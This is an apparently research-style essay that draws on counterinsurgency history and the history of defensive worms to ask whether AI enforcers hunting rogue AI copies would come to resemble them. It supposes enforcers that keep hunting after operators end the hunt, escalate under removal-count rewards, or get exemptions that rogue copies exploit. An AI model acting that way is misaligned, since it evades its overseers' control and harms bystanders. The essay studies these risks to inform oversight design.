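Governments don't choose their methods at random. Siroky and Dzutsati's study of the North Caucasus tested theories that link indiscriminate violence to how much information an army has. An army that can't tell who the insurgents are is already in trouble, so its later defeat may have little to do with its brutality. Brutality may also look more effective than it is, if governments save it for rebels who are weak enough to crush.

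Testimony can also mislead. Researchers have interviewed many victims of government violence who became insurgents, but Lyall points out that people who considered joining and stayed home rarely appear in the evidence. Counts can mislead too. In 1941, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo, and the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74. The increase came mostly from bands splitting in half because large groups had become too dangerous, rather than from a backlash. A rogue lineage under attack might similarly split into smaller, more numerous copies, and operators who counted copies would think they were losing.

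Even allowing for these biases, the statistics support organisational matching more than the other kinds, and only where it means getting close enough to the population to recognise the enemy. None of these researchers measured the separate effect of tactics such as ambushes. The evidence for brutality is the weakest, as one careful study found that it suppressed attacks for three months and two found that it helped the insurgents. Arreguín-Toft's theory is more favourable to brutality than most, but he thinks it always backfires on a government that wants lasting political control, as it did on France in Algeria. Phoenix, the programme he credits with the most success in Vietnam, relied on intelligence about particular people. The policy of forcing villagers into fortified hamlets, which he also counts as barbarism, turned many of them into supporters of the guerrillas.

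Convergence may happen even if imitation fails in the long run, as long as it seems to work in the short run to people who are losing. Arreguín-Toft describes strong states turning to barbarism when a war drags on, because it spares their own soldiers. He notes that bombing campaigns usually begin with an effort to avoid civilians, sometimes at real risk to the pilots, and in most cases escalate until governments accept civilian deaths or aim for them. A 24% fall in attacks within ninety days would encourage a desperate commander, and a similar result would encourage an operator who measured only how many rogue copies an enforcer removed each month.

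There is some evidence for the premise that a government doesn't easily restore limits it has removed. Arreguín-Toft cites Laura Donohue's history of British counterterrorist law in Northern Ireland, in which "temporary" emergency measures worked well at first but never proved temporary. Insurgents found ways around them, and the government responded with new restrictions. This is one country's experience, and it concerns laws rather than weapons.

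### Conditions for applying the results to software

The evidence of backlash applies to enforcers only if bystanders have something the operators need, such as the information they had in Iraq. Computer owners and hosting companies might also have useful information, and would probably share less of it after an enforcer wiped their machines. If operators could find every copy of the rogue AI from network traffic alone, they would lose much less by angering owners.

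Computer owners also can't join a rogue lineage the way villagers join guerrillas. They could still help it by refusing updates or blocking enforcers, and some might host copies deliberately. It is uncertain how much this would help, because few people would feel loyal to software that had stolen their processing power. Backlash against enforcers might therefore be milder than backlash against an army, and people might blame the government that sent the enforcers rather than help the lineage.

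Lyall offers two explanations for the suppression he found. One is that villagers may blame the insurgents for drawing shellfire and press them to stop, which works best on weak groups that rely on local support. A lineage that runs on hacked machines doesn't need its hosts' approval, so damaging their computers would put no such pressure on it. The other is that large-scale violence disrupts an insurgency's supplies. This could carry over, since a copy can't run on a machine that an enforcer has destroyed. But in Arreguín-Toft's account of the Murid War, Russia won by clearing the forests that hid the fighters. Operators could do something similar, with less harm than destroying machines, by patching the flaws that let copies in.

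Arreguín-Toft's theory also assumes that time favours the weak side, because the strong side's public tires of the war. Operators could face the same impatience if enforcers caused outages for months without a clear result. They would face less of it if the enforcers worked unnoticed, which gives operators a motive for stealth unrelated to the rogue AI. A lineage might also gain from delay by replacing its models with better ones as companies release them, which guerrillas can't do.

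The averages from past wars also come from many separate conflicts, most of which never threatened the whole world. A government facing a single severe outbreak couldn't rely on being right on average. But unlike generals, operators could randomly assign networks to careful removal or to faster, rougher treatment, then compare reinfections and owners' reports over a year rather than ninety days. Such a trial would remove much of the selection bias that makes the war studies hard to interpret, provided the operators began it before they were losing.

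## Counterinsurgent forces that came to resemble their enemies

Histories of single campaigns can show how an army changes while it is fighting, because they often record who proposed a change, who approved it and what happened when the war ended. Averages over hundreds of wars can't show this. The campaigns also allow a rough test of the general explanations that sociologists and military writers have suggested for why opponents might grow alike.

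### Why opponents might grow alike

In his 1904 essay *The Sociology of Conflict*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that fighting changes each side internally. In peacetime the members of a group can go their own ways, but a group at war has no energy to waste on disputes among its members. It centralises and tolerates less dissent. Two groups that both do this will grow more alike even if neither copies the other.

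Simmel added that a group may lose its unity when it loses its enemy, and that shrewd leaders sometimes make sure it always has one. An agency that has run enforcers for years might have a similar reason to keep finding rogue AI.

A group may also prefer its enemy to be well organised. In 1894 a British royal commission concluded that strong unions were good for employers and strong employers' associations were good for workers, because one large dispute that the two sides could settle did less damage than constant small ones. Simmel thought it was easier to win individual fights against a scattered enemy than to reach a settlement with it. The sociologist Lewis Coser turned many of Simmel's remarks into propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), and he limited the one about preferring an organised enemy to sides of roughly equal strength.

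A rogue lineage could be an extremely scattered enemy. If its copies act independently, none can surrender for the others, and operators have to find every one. The operators might decide that only a scattered force could do that.

Kenneth Waltz's theory that competition makes states more alike offers a more direct reason for copying. States adopt the military methods that have worked best for their rivals because they may lose the next war if they don't. But the theory predicts that states copy winners. An army much stronger than the guerrillas it is fighting would copy them only if it believed they had the better method, and it might not believe that until it had fought a long war without winning.

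In *The Dragons and the Snakes* (2020), the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen gives an evolutionary account of how states such as Russia and China (the dragons) and groups such as al-Qaeda (the snakes) came to fight alike. He argues that American dominance in conventional war pushed both towards similar ways of avoiding it, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. A review in Small Wars Journal describes each learning to fight like the other. So they grew alike by responding to a common opponent, the United States and its allies, rather than by fighting each other.

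Kilcullen even thinks that being hunted made some groups less like their hunters. Drone strikes removed the people who were easiest to find, leaving the groups that were hardest to target. Lewis (2020), reviewing Kilcullen's *The Dragons and the Snakes* in a CIA journal, describes how al-Qaeda became largely leaderless, while other militants learned to disperse and sometimes to work underground. The groups' equipment did become more like that of Western armies, because they could buy phones, satellite navigation and hobby drones and use them to aim artillery or attack from the air.

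Lewis finds the argument persuasive but thinks Kilcullen struggles to show that the leaders of these states and groups adapted intentionally. Kilcullen's main evidence about Russian doctrine is a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, who was describing what he thought the West was doing to Russia. If Russia adopted the methods in the speech, it was copying an enemy it had partly imagined. Operators who had never examined a rogue copy could make the same mistake by removing an enforcer's constraints to match abilities the rogue lineage didn't have.

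### Organisation, conduct and loyalty

A force can resemble its enemy in organisation, in conduct or, most deeply, in loyalty. Organisation is how the force arranges its units, information and authority. Conduct is how its members treat the enemy and bystanders. Loyalty is whether it still obeys the government that sent it to fight.

Of the four traits, speed depends mostly on organisation, especially on how many people have to approve an action. Stealth, seizure of resources and tolerance of collateral damage are kinds of conduct. Loyalty is the most serious depth of resemblance for AI, because an enforcer that stopped obeying its operators would itself be a rogue AI. Resemblance at one depth needn't lead to resemblance at another. For example, an army can adopt small independent teams without starting to mistreat civilians.

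### Pseudo-gangs in Kenya and Rhodesia

Between 1952 and 1960 the British fought an uprising in Kenya by a movement they called the Mau Mau. The army knew little about who the fighters were or where to find them. Frank Kitson, an officer who collected intelligence in one district, responded with pseudo-gangs, teams of soldiers and captured insurgents who posed as Mau Mau bands. In *Pseudo Operations and Counterinsurgency*, a study for the US Army War College, Cline (2005) traces how the practice developed in Kenya and elsewhere.

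Kitson began by planning small camps where a few Africans could help with interrogations and visit informers. He then discovered that captured Mau Mau were willing to work against their former comrades. They trained the army's African soldiers to pass as insurgents and went into the field with them. Headquarters approved the method only after a number of operations. Within about a year, the teams had around 200 members.

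Kitson called preparing a prisoner "taming". His men first chained the prisoner and gave him only the most basic food, then gradually accepted him as a friend, and finally let him carry weapons and go out alone. Once the system was running smoothly, this could take as little as 24 hours. Prisoners also knew they could be hanged if they refused, since the British had hanged about 1,000 captured guerrillas by 1956. Cline finds it surprising that so few of the tamed prisoners deserted, and credits good leadership and close-knit units.

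In Malaya, where the British ran similar teams, observers disagreed about why captured insurgents cooperated. Robert Thompson, one of the campaign's civilian planners, thought they needed a new organisation to belong to after giving up communism. Another writer thought they wanted to kill everyone who knew of their defection before the news reached the squads that punished traitors. Operators who captured a rogue copy couldn't count on either motive. They could change its weights, but would then have to trust their training methods.

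The teams deliberately hid who they were from the start. Kitson had a practical reason to limit their violence. If soldiers always attacked a gang just after the pseudo-gang had visited it, the Mau Mau would work out what was happening. The teams therefore mostly collected information, attacked only in self-defence or when a target was particularly valuable, and tried to take prisoners. An AI enforcer that posed as a member of a rogue lineage would have the same reason not to delete every copy it met.

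To keep their disguise convincing, Kitson's men had to copy some of the enemy's behaviour. Posing as Mau Mau leaders, they sometimes ordered beatings and fines, usually for offences that the Mau Mau punished with death. The Kenya Regiment, which Kitson didn't control, soon used the method for another purpose, running its own disguised operations to kill guerrillas. Junior officers made the change in Kenya, and their superiors accepted it afterwards. The change mostly went no further than the disguise required, and the campaign that made the disguise necessary ended in 1960.

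In Rhodesia, where a white-minority government was fighting two African nationalist armies, ZANLA and ZIPRA, the idea again came from lower in the chain of command. To get better intelligence, regional headquarters set up a team of two African policemen and four captured insurgents in January 1973. In November, Major Ron Reid-Daly began forming a much larger unit called the Selous Scouts. It grew from about 120 men to about 1,500 and eventually recruited some 800 former insurgents.

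Reid-Daly's original rule was close to Kitson's. The Scouts were to kill insurgents only if the insurgents had seen through the disguise or the target was worth exposing a team. Otherwise they passed on what they had learned, and other soldiers attacked. Rhodesian military intelligence estimated in 1978 that the Scouts were responsible for 68% of insurgent deaths inside the country.

The Scouts then turned increasingly to raids across the border. Cline traces much of the pressure for these raids to repeated requests from the unit's own leaders. Reid-Daly wrote that the raids boosted morale and relieved the tedium of undercover work. In August 1976, 84 Scouts drove into a ZANLA camp at Nyadzonya in Mozambique, in vehicles painted like those of the Mozambican army, and killed about 1,000 people. The United Nations had registered it as a refugee camp. Even by Reid-Daly's account, most of the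 dead were unarmed guerrillas standing on parade. Gunfire also set the camp's hospital on fire, and the patients burned to death.

The Selous Scouts seem to have grown more tolerant of collateral damage partly because of success and boredom, which is closer to drift than to convergence with their enemy. People who argue for convergence usually assume that forces abandon restraint because they are losing, but the Scouts were probably Rhodesia's most effective unit, and their record may have made their proposals harder to refuse. Using columns of armoured vehicles didn't make them more like guerrillas either. An AI enforcer could behave similarly without being bored. If its training rewarded it for the number of copies of a rogue AI it removed, it might keep proposing attacks on larger targets.

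The disguised teams came to resemble their enemy, and sometimes behaved worse. They broke local customs to turn villagers against the guerrillas, and posed as members of one nationalist army to start fights with the other. One team staged a fake attack on a village under government protection. The real ZANLA groups nearby were so ashamed of having done less that they began to mortar the village regularly. If enforcers posed as rogue copies and demonstrated an attack, the real copies could likewise learn from them.

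To keep the Scouts from being shot by their own side, commanders declared "frozen areas", which other security forces had to leave while the Scouts worked there. This reduced accidental shootings, though it didn't prevent them all, and it also removed people who might have noticed abuses. An enforcer that looked like rogue AI would need a similar exemption from other security software, and a real rogue copy could use that exemption to hide.

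The Scouts checked each captured insurgent's loyalty to the unit but didn't ask him to be loyal to Rhodesia. This was realistic, since he had been fighting to overthrow its government, but it meant the government could rely on these men only as long as it could rely on the unit. The Scouts never rebelled. The Rhodesian government never reversed the other changes, and the unit ended in 1980, when Zimbabwe became independent under leaders the Scouts had hunted.

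A loosely organised enemy was easier to impersonate. The Scouts had more success against ZANLA, whose groups had no radios and little central control, than against the more disciplined ZIPRA. So a scattered enemy, which Simmel thought was hard to defeat, is also vulnerable to infiltration. Copies of an AI could be much harder to deceive if they used cryptographic keys to recognise each other, unless the enforcers captured a copy with its keys.

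### The French army in Algeria

France lost its war in Indochina in 1954 to the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement. Later that year the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war for Algerian independence. Some French officers had concluded from Indochina that an army had to organise and indoctrinate the population as the Viet Minh had done. They applied these lessons against the FLN in a doctrine called *guerre révolutionnaire* (revolutionary war).

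*Vanguards of the Counter-revolution* describes the doctrine as a complete worldview for its supporters, based on fierce anti-communism, totalitarian methods and the army's entry into politics. The doctrine wasn't explicitly far-right, but these assumptions made it easy for the far right to adopt, and many of its theorists held far-right views or joined far-right movements.

In 1957 the army took charge of security in Algiers, where the FLN had been planting bombs. Soldiers set up a system of block wardens to watch residents and used torture widely to get information. Captain Paul-Alain Léger ran a network of captured FLN members whom he had forced to change sides by torturing them or threatening their families. They went back to the old city disguised as street sweepers and municipal workers, planted forged documents and spread rumours of treachery. Between April and September the FLN killed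 many of its own members in the resulting panic.

Roger Trinquier, a French colonel, gave the best-known defence of such methods in *La Guerre moderne* (1961). He argued that a captured terrorist who refused to talk should expect specialists to force the information out of him. Theatrum Belli's *Terrorisme et contre-insurrection* dates an apparent first version of the book to 30 November 1958, more than a year after the fighting in Algiers. Officers had discussed revolutionary war before then, but Trinquier seems to have written his defence after the army had used the methods. Operators who want to know how an AI enforcer is changing might learn more from its records than from its official rules, since the rules may be written after its behaviour changes.

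The FLN's conduct explains less of the French army's use of torture in Algeria than the army claimed. The army gave FLN terrorism as its main justification, but Branche, in *Torture of terrorists?*, rejects this explanation because terrorism was neither the FLN's main form of action nor the army's true target. Torture in Algeria was also older than the war. The journalist Claude Bourdet had accused the Algerian police of it in 1951. The war probably spread the practice through the army, and officers borrowed some methods from former enemies.

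The FLN also turned the pseudo-gang method against the French, who armed about 1,000 Algerian volunteers as an anti-FLN guerrilla group called Force K. Most of its members either belonged to the FLN already or joined it soon afterwards. They impressed the French with the corpses of dissidents and members of rival groups, whom they passed off as FLN fighters. When the French discovered this and attacked Force K, about 600 men escaped to the FLN with their weapons. The FLN had taken over the unit, so this isn't an example of a force coming to resemble its enemy by fighting it. The deception worked because the French judged the unit by the bodies it produced.

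The army's loyalty broke down in stages. In May 1958, officers in Algiers joined a revolt by French settlers against the government in Paris. The crisis brought Charles de Gaulle to power. The officers expected him to keep Algeria French, but he moved towards Algerian self-determination. In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers with the support of several units, but the putsch collapsed within days. Some of the rebels joined the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), which used terrorism in Algeria and mainland France.

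*Vanguards of the Counter-revolution* finds that supporters of the doctrine were prominent in all of these events. An essay in Small Wars Journal calls the putsch the logical result of almost ten years in which the army became more political and more alienated, and criticises accounts that treat it as sudden or irrational. But not every believer in the doctrine rebelled. The army had retired Trinquier in January 1961, and he was in Athens, on his way to help build an army in the Congolese province of Katanga, when he heard about the putsch, according to an obituary in Theatrum Belli.

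By then the rebels resembled the FLN at all three depths. They worked in secret cells, killed civilians and fought the French state, though they wanted the opposite outcome. They had broken with the government because it was willing to stop fighting when many of them believed they were winning. An AI enforcer could similarly carry on after its operators decide to end the hunt, perhaps because the hunt is doing too much harm. The kill switch that Vermeer considered optional is a defence against this.

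The officers had made the change themselves, by learning in the field and then teaching one another. The government tolerated the change until the officers rebelled, then dissolved a parachute regiment that had taken part and imprisoned several leaders. These measures reversed the disloyalty, but the army had already tortured people.

### American special operations in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal initiated the change in Iraq as commander of the American special operations task force hunting al-Qaeda in Iraq, then led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. McChrystal (2011) argued in *It Takes a Network*, a *Foreign Policy* article, that his force had to become a network to beat one. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) gives the article's title as "Becoming the Enemy".

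Marauder06's *GEN McChrystal* quotes a passage from the article about the start of this process. Officers at a small base outside Baghdad began to draw al-Qaeda in Iraq on whiteboards, and McChrystal admits that they initially saw the enemy as they saw themselves, though the two were not alike. They abandoned that picture before they set out to make their own force more like the enemy by reorganising it.

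The task force brought together intelligence analysts, drone operators, combat teams and specialists in captured phones and documents. Operations that had taken days now took hours. Information from one raid could lead to a second the same night and then a third, sometimes against people the force hadn't heard of at the start of the evening. According to McChrystal's account, quoted on the blog Isegoria, the task force carried out 18 raids across Iraq in August 2004 and about 300 in August 2006. That is a nearly seventeenfold increase, though the Wilson Quarterly's summary gives a tenfold increase in daily operations.

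McChrystal's figures are good evidence that the force became faster, and he says it had to operate at a speed nobody had considered before. But the figures don't show whether al-Qaeda in Iraq sped up in response, as it would in a same-trait race, or whether the force was winning. August 2006 fell in one of the most violent periods of the war, and Lewis describes al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, Islamic State, shrinking under Western pressure and then growing back when that pressure eased.

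Modern communications may explain much of the reorganisation. Phones, drones and video links would have helped a special operations force share information faster against almost any enemy, and large companies were reorganising around similar tools. The task force resembled the insurgents in how quickly its teams shared information, but it kept a chain of command that reached the president.

Its conduct is harder to assess. If one raid in a hundred goes to the wrong house, 18 raids a month lead to one mistake every five or six months, while 300 a month lead to three mistakes a month. Harm to bystanders rises nearly seventeenfold even though the soldiers are just as careful. Similarly, an AI enforcer that became much faster would also need to become more accurate to avoid doing more damage overall.

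The best-documented criticism comes from Afghanistan, where McChrystal took command in 2009. He called night operations essential in his March 2010 guidance, which Small Wars Journal quotes. Commando raids nearly tripled between 2009 and 2011, according to Bloomberg's *Afghanistan Raids by U.S. Commandos Almost Triple Since 2009, NATO Says* (2011). Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst, told Bloomberg that raids increased because ordinary troops had taken over more of the work of protecting the population, which freed special forces for raids.

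Ditz, in *US Raids in Afghanistan Triple Since 2009*, written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, accuses the soldiers of raiding seemingly random houses and killing innocent people. In one raid they attacked an Afghan member of parliament's home and killed one of her relatives. President Hamid Karzai repeatedly demanded an end to raids on homes, but NATO officials replied that their UN mandate didn't require his permission. Ditz opposed the war and gives no rate of mistaken raids, so his account can't establish whether individual raids had become more dangerous, but it does show that the people living with the risk had little say over it.

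McChrystal had redesigned the force in Iraq, and the drawdown there freed men and methods for another war, so the changes spread instead of being reversed. The force stayed loyal throughout. McChrystal left without resistance when President Obama accepted his resignation in 2010, after a magazine reported his staff's disparaging remarks about civilian officials. An army can apparently copy much of an insurgency's speed and flexibility while staying obedient.

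### Forces that grew less like their enemies

People close to the fighting began all these changes. McChrystal was senior enough to order them himself, while Kitson and the first Rhodesian teams acted before their superiors had decided on a policy. This suggests that a force becomes more like its enemy when the hunters choose the methods, and less like it when someone outside the hunt has the power and a reason to change them.

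In the Philippines, government units began to imitate guerrillas less closely because the guerrillas had adapted and close imitation had become less useful, not because an outsider forbade it. During the Huk rebellion of 1946 to 1955, a government unit called Force X posed as Huk guerrillas. One such group spent three months winning the confidence of the rebel leadership on the island of Panay, then invited the commanders to a barbecue and ambushed them. The Huks learned about these tricks, so when the government later created another disguised unit, Charlie Company, it usually avoided contact with real guerrillas and sent out small reconnaissance teams, sometimes in uniform.

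Northern Ireland is a better test of outside authority. British troops arrived in 1969, and in the early 1970s the authorities interned suspects without trial while some soldiers patrolled in plain clothes and unmarked cars. The government then ended internment in 1975 and, from 1976, gave the police the lead, with the army in support. It also stopped giving newly convicted paramilitary prisoners a special status, because it wanted people to see them as ordinary criminals. Ministers were trying to make the state look as different as possible from the groups it was fighting.

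This partly supports the explanation. Ministers and officials, who had to answer to Parliament, courts and critics abroad, made the main decisions while most of the units involved were still in the field. Conflict-related deaths fell from nearly 500 in 1972 to a little over 100 in 1977, although the policy was only one of several possible causes. But secret work changed less. In 2012, Desmond de Silva's official review of the 1989 murder of the lawyer Patrick Finucane found that state employees had actively furthered and facilitated it.

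So outside authority seems to reduce resemblance mostly in conduct that outsiders can see. A government might similarly require its ordinary enforcers to ask owners' permission and publish every removal, while a separate group continued to pose secretly as rogue copies. Anyone who judged the system by its published removals would miss the enforcers who most resembled the enemy.

### Which campaigns historians remember

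The wars in Kenya, Rhodesia, Algeria and Iraq are famous partly for their disguises, torture, mutiny and night raids, and writers remember an army that came to resemble its enemy more readily than one that did routine guard duty. These few cases, out of the 286 insurgencies in Lyall and Wilson's data, can show that armies sometimes come to resemble insurgents and how it happened, but not how often.

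The most famous units were also usually small parts of larger forces. About 325,000 of the 500,000 French troops in Indochina were Indochinese, which would have suited them to disguised operations, yet the French used virtually all of them in conventional units. More than 180,000 Algerians served with the French in Algeria, also mostly in conventional roles. These soldiers are much better evidence than Léger's street sweepers of whether an army as a whole came to resemble its enemy.

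Mechanisation, which Lyall and Wilson blame for many defeats by insurgents, changed armies more than any of these disguised units did, and it made them less like their enemies. Habit, budgets and preparation for some other war can therefore outweigh the pressure to resemble an enemy. Governments might similarly keep buying the AI enforcers that suit their existing security agencies long after those enforcers have stopped working well.

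The sources have biases. Much of what Cline reports about Kenya and Rhodesia comes from Kitson and Reid-Daly, and McChrystal is the source for his own raid figures. Commanders have reasons to exaggerate successes and describe abuses as regrettable exceptions. Cline also set out to draw lessons from pseudo operations, which he calls very successful, and he says much less about campaigns in which governments considered and rejected them.

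Secrecy biases the record the other way. De Silva's findings on the Finucane murder took 23 years to appear, and other forces may have copied their enemies without anybody writing it down. Turkey's Special Teams show how hard such cases are to interpret. They fought Kurdish insurgents in civilian clothes or something like insurgent uniform. Cline mentions accusations that they executed suspects, and reports that many members came from a right-wing nationalist party. They apparently didn't recruit former insurgents, who could have passed on the enemy's habits. The executions, if they happened, might reflect the war or the kind of men who volunteered for it.

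A fairer test would take a random sample of campaigns and compare each force's organisation, conduct and loyalty at the start and end. Researchers would have to do the same for armies that weren't fighting insurgents, in case all armies of the period were changing in that direction. The records of most wars are too poor for this. Operators of AI enforcers could keep better records from the first day, including for enforcers that nobody expects to change.

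## Programs released to hunt other programs

For more than fifty years, people have released programs that pursue other programs across networks. Researchers have studied many of them closely, and they can take a captured program apart to see what its author built into it, which they can't do with an army. These hunters were much simpler than AI agents and didn't learn from their targets. Any change in their behaviour came from their authors, apart from copying errors.

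### Reaper and the dispute over good viruses

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself instead of just moving. He also wrote Reaper, which travelled the same network and deleted Creeper. Reaper moved much as Creeper did because it was designed that way. Creeper didn't resist, so Reaper didn't need to change, and neither program is known to have done any harm.

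A program can go out of control even when it isn't fighting another program. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory wrote one that found idle workstations and used them to compute parts of an animation, as the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev recounts in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). It could not check that its copies were accurate. When the researchers left it running overnight, corrupted copies often crashed machines across the whole network, so the researchers stopped the experiments. Digital vermin would pose the same risk to strangers' computers.

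Fred Cohen, who carried out the first scientific experiments with computer viruses, still thought self-copying programs could be useful. His 1991 paper *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* argued that researchers had neglected the possibility, according to Zandi's *Computer Virus* (2014). One of his examples was a maintenance virus that would delete old files and check for errors. It would enter only machines where the administrator had left a particular file to allow it in, and copies that did too little work would shut down.

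In Alive Magazine's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen defined a benevolent virus as one used for good purposes. He said even an extremely malicious virus could seem beneficial to people using it against an enemy. By that standard, an enforcer would count as benevolent whenever its target was bad enough, whatever it did to bystanders. Cohen said colleagues had blackballed him over the idea of benevolent viruses, and WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008) reported that anti-malware researchers still generally reacted to it with distaste.

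Bontchev made the fullest case against beneficial viruses. He asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Then he applied these to "anti-virus" viruses, which several people had written to spread between files and remove hostile viruses. Ten of the twelve held. Whoever releases such a virus can't control where it goes or easily replace copies that have a bug. It changes people's files without permission, and an attacker can easily adapt it to do damage. Security software can't tell a good virus from a bad one, and users waste as much time on a false alarm as on a real infection.

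Bontchev's simplest objection was that an ordinary anti-virus program does the job better. One copy per computer is enough, and the owner stays in charge of it.

Removing a hostile program isn't evidence of good intentions. Bontchev describes the Den_Zuko virus, which removed an older virus, Brain, and took its place. Programs that compete for the same machines benefit from deleting each other.

But Bontchev didn't reject all self-copying. In his best example, a company's anti-virus package copies its latest version to each computer that logs in to the network. Users can refuse the update, but then they can't use the network. This package met all twelve conditions. It also counted as a virus by Cohen's definition, which was broad enough to include a program for duplicating disks, so the two men were partly arguing about what a virus was.

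They agreed that owners should invite a good virus in. Bontchev thought that asking at the moment of infection could be dangerous, for example if the request held up a hospital computer that was about to do something urgent for a patient. He proposed that owners send a digitally signed invitation beforehand, and that the program stay out if it had no invitation. Enforcers could therefore get consent without being slowed down. An enforcer with invitations from a million owners could act at once on any of their machines, without waiting for each owner to reply.

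### Welchia

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster started spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another program, Welchia, also known as Nachi, began entering large numbers of computers uninvited through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to install the Microsoft patch that would keep Blaster out. Its author had programmed it to delete itself from 1 January 2004, according to Johanns, writing for the technology site Smarter MSP.

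Some people initially took Welchia for a good worm. But when too many computers on one network tried to download the patch, the traffic could bring the network down, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. Welchia also sent out a flood of messages in search of more machines. It disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, so passengers in Vancouver had to queue to check in by hand, and it interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled Medicaid and child support, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*.

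Welchia, a worm released to remove the Blaster worm, harmed the US Navy more than Blaster did. The Navy's anti-virus software recognised Blaster and kept it out of the network, but had not yet been updated to detect Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 computers came almost to a standstill. The Navy already had the patch that would have protected them and had been about to install it that week, but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems.

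Accounts of the severity differ. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and told a security mailing list that this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Officials quoted in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) said the network never fully crashed and people could still use the programs on their own computers. According to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), the Navy said by the next day that it had contained the worm, which had reached only the unclassified part of the network.

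Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions, which the manufacturer called the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines, according to Poulsen's *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (2003). The infected machines began searching aggressively for other machines to enter. The banks' intrusion detection systems detected the unusual traffic and cut them off, according to HITB's *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (2003). There was no reason for the banks' defences to treat Welchia differently from the worm it was hunting, a problem Bontchev had predicted nine years earlier.

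Welchia was fast, entered without permission, used other people's machines and bandwidth, and did a lot of collateral damage. It had all four traits when its author released it. The author had copied Blaster's way of spreading, which caused most of the damage. Blaster was only a week old and didn't react to Welchia, so the traits didn't come from a long fight between the two.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Benevolent Worms* (2008), thought this resemblance was unavoidable. Good software distribution gives users a choice and lets them uninstall the program, while a successful worm doesn't ask, stays quiet and is hard to stop. Making a program better in one of these ways makes it worse in the other, so an author who wants a hunter to spread well will tend to make it behave like the thing it hunts.

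Worm writers responded to one another in the worm war of 2004. The Netsky worms contained insults aimed at the people who wrote Bagle and Mydoom, and some versions removed those worms from the machines they entered. By June there were about 29 versions of Netsky, 28 of Bagle and 10 of Mydoom. Netsky had first appeared in mid-February, so it averaged a new version about every four days. The fight made the writers release new versions faster, but all three families were hostile from the start, and a count of versions can't show whether they became more alike.

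### The vigilantes and Mirai

In August 2016 researchers found Mirai, malware that took over home routers and internet-connected cameras and used them to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Owners rarely updated these devices or changed the default passwords. Several anonymous programmers decided to deal with the problem without asking the owners.

The earliest of their programs, Wifatch, had been spreading since at least November 2014, so Mirai can't have influenced it. It entered devices with weak passwords, removed other malware, closed the opening it had come through and left a message telling owners to change their password. Its creators, who called themselves the White Team, said they got the idea from a paper about Carna, a network of insecure devices that an anonymous researcher had used without permission to survey the internet. So they were copying another well-meaning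 intruder rather than an enemy. They published Wifatch's code in October 2015.

Researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016. It blocked the openings that Mirai used, and it had no tools for attacking websites but many for spreading to other devices. Unlike Wifatch, it hid its files and activity on the devices it entered. Its author, who was never identified, could have repurposed hundreds of thousands of devices at any time.

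BrickerBot appeared in April 2017, when the security company Radware recorded 1,895 attacks on a decoy device in four days. It wiped the storage of the devices it entered and cut them off from the internet, which made many of them useless. Its creator announced its retirement that December and claimed it had disabled more than ten million devices, a figure that nobody has confirmed.

| Hunter | Speed | Stealth | Seizure of resources | Collateral damage |
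|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Moved by itself | None known | Slight | None known |
| Welchia | Spread without approval | Entered without telling owners | Machines and bandwidth, until 2004 | Severe network disruption |
| Wifatch | Spread without approval | Partial, since it left owners a message | Stayed on devices | Little reported |
| Hajime | Spread without approval | Hid its files and activity | Stayed on devices | Little reported |
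| BrickerBot | Attacked without approval | Anonymous author, obvious damage | Destroyed devices rather than keeping them | Loss of the device |

BrickerBot did more harm to device owners than Mirai. A camera infected with Mirai usually kept working, and the main victims were the websites it attacked. BrickerBot protected those websites by destroying the camera. Someone who judged BrickerBot only by how many devices it took from Mirai would have thought it the best of the three.

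As far as anyone knows, these programs had different authors, and Hajime was still spreading after BrickerBot's author retired it. They therefore don't appear to be one campaign that became harsher as the fight went on. BrickerBot was already destructive in the first version that Radware saw. Its author changed the commands slightly within an hour, but the result for the device's owner was the same.

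The fight may still have affected BrickerBot's author. He claimed that the attacks of 2016 had dismayed him and that nothing milder had made manufacturers act. If that is true, the conflict pushed him towards accepting collateral damage before he wrote any code, and an analyst comparing versions of BrickerBot would find no trace of it. Somebody studying AI enforcers could miss the same effect, because operators who had watched a rogue lineage do damage for a year could release an enforcer that was ruthless from its first day. It would seem never to have converged with the rogue AI.

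The lack of permission explains much of the rest. Hajime protected a device only until somebody restarted it. A lasting repair needed a new password or an update from the manufacturer, and a stranger can't easily arrange either. An uninvited hunter therefore had to stay on the device, keep coming back, or make it unusable. The options would have been the same against a weaker opponent than Mirai.

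### Removal with a court's permission

Police have removed malware from thousands of private computers without releasing anything that spreads. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, malware that criminals used to get ransomware and other programs into companies. German police then used those servers to send infected computers an update that would remove Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave administrators about three months to find out what else the criminals had installed.

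In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder remote access, from hundreds of American email servers. Hackers had put them there by exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software. The FBI deleted the web shells by sending a command through them, and tried to tell the owners afterwards. It didn't fix the flaws or look for other malware, so a server was still vulnerable if its owner did nothing.

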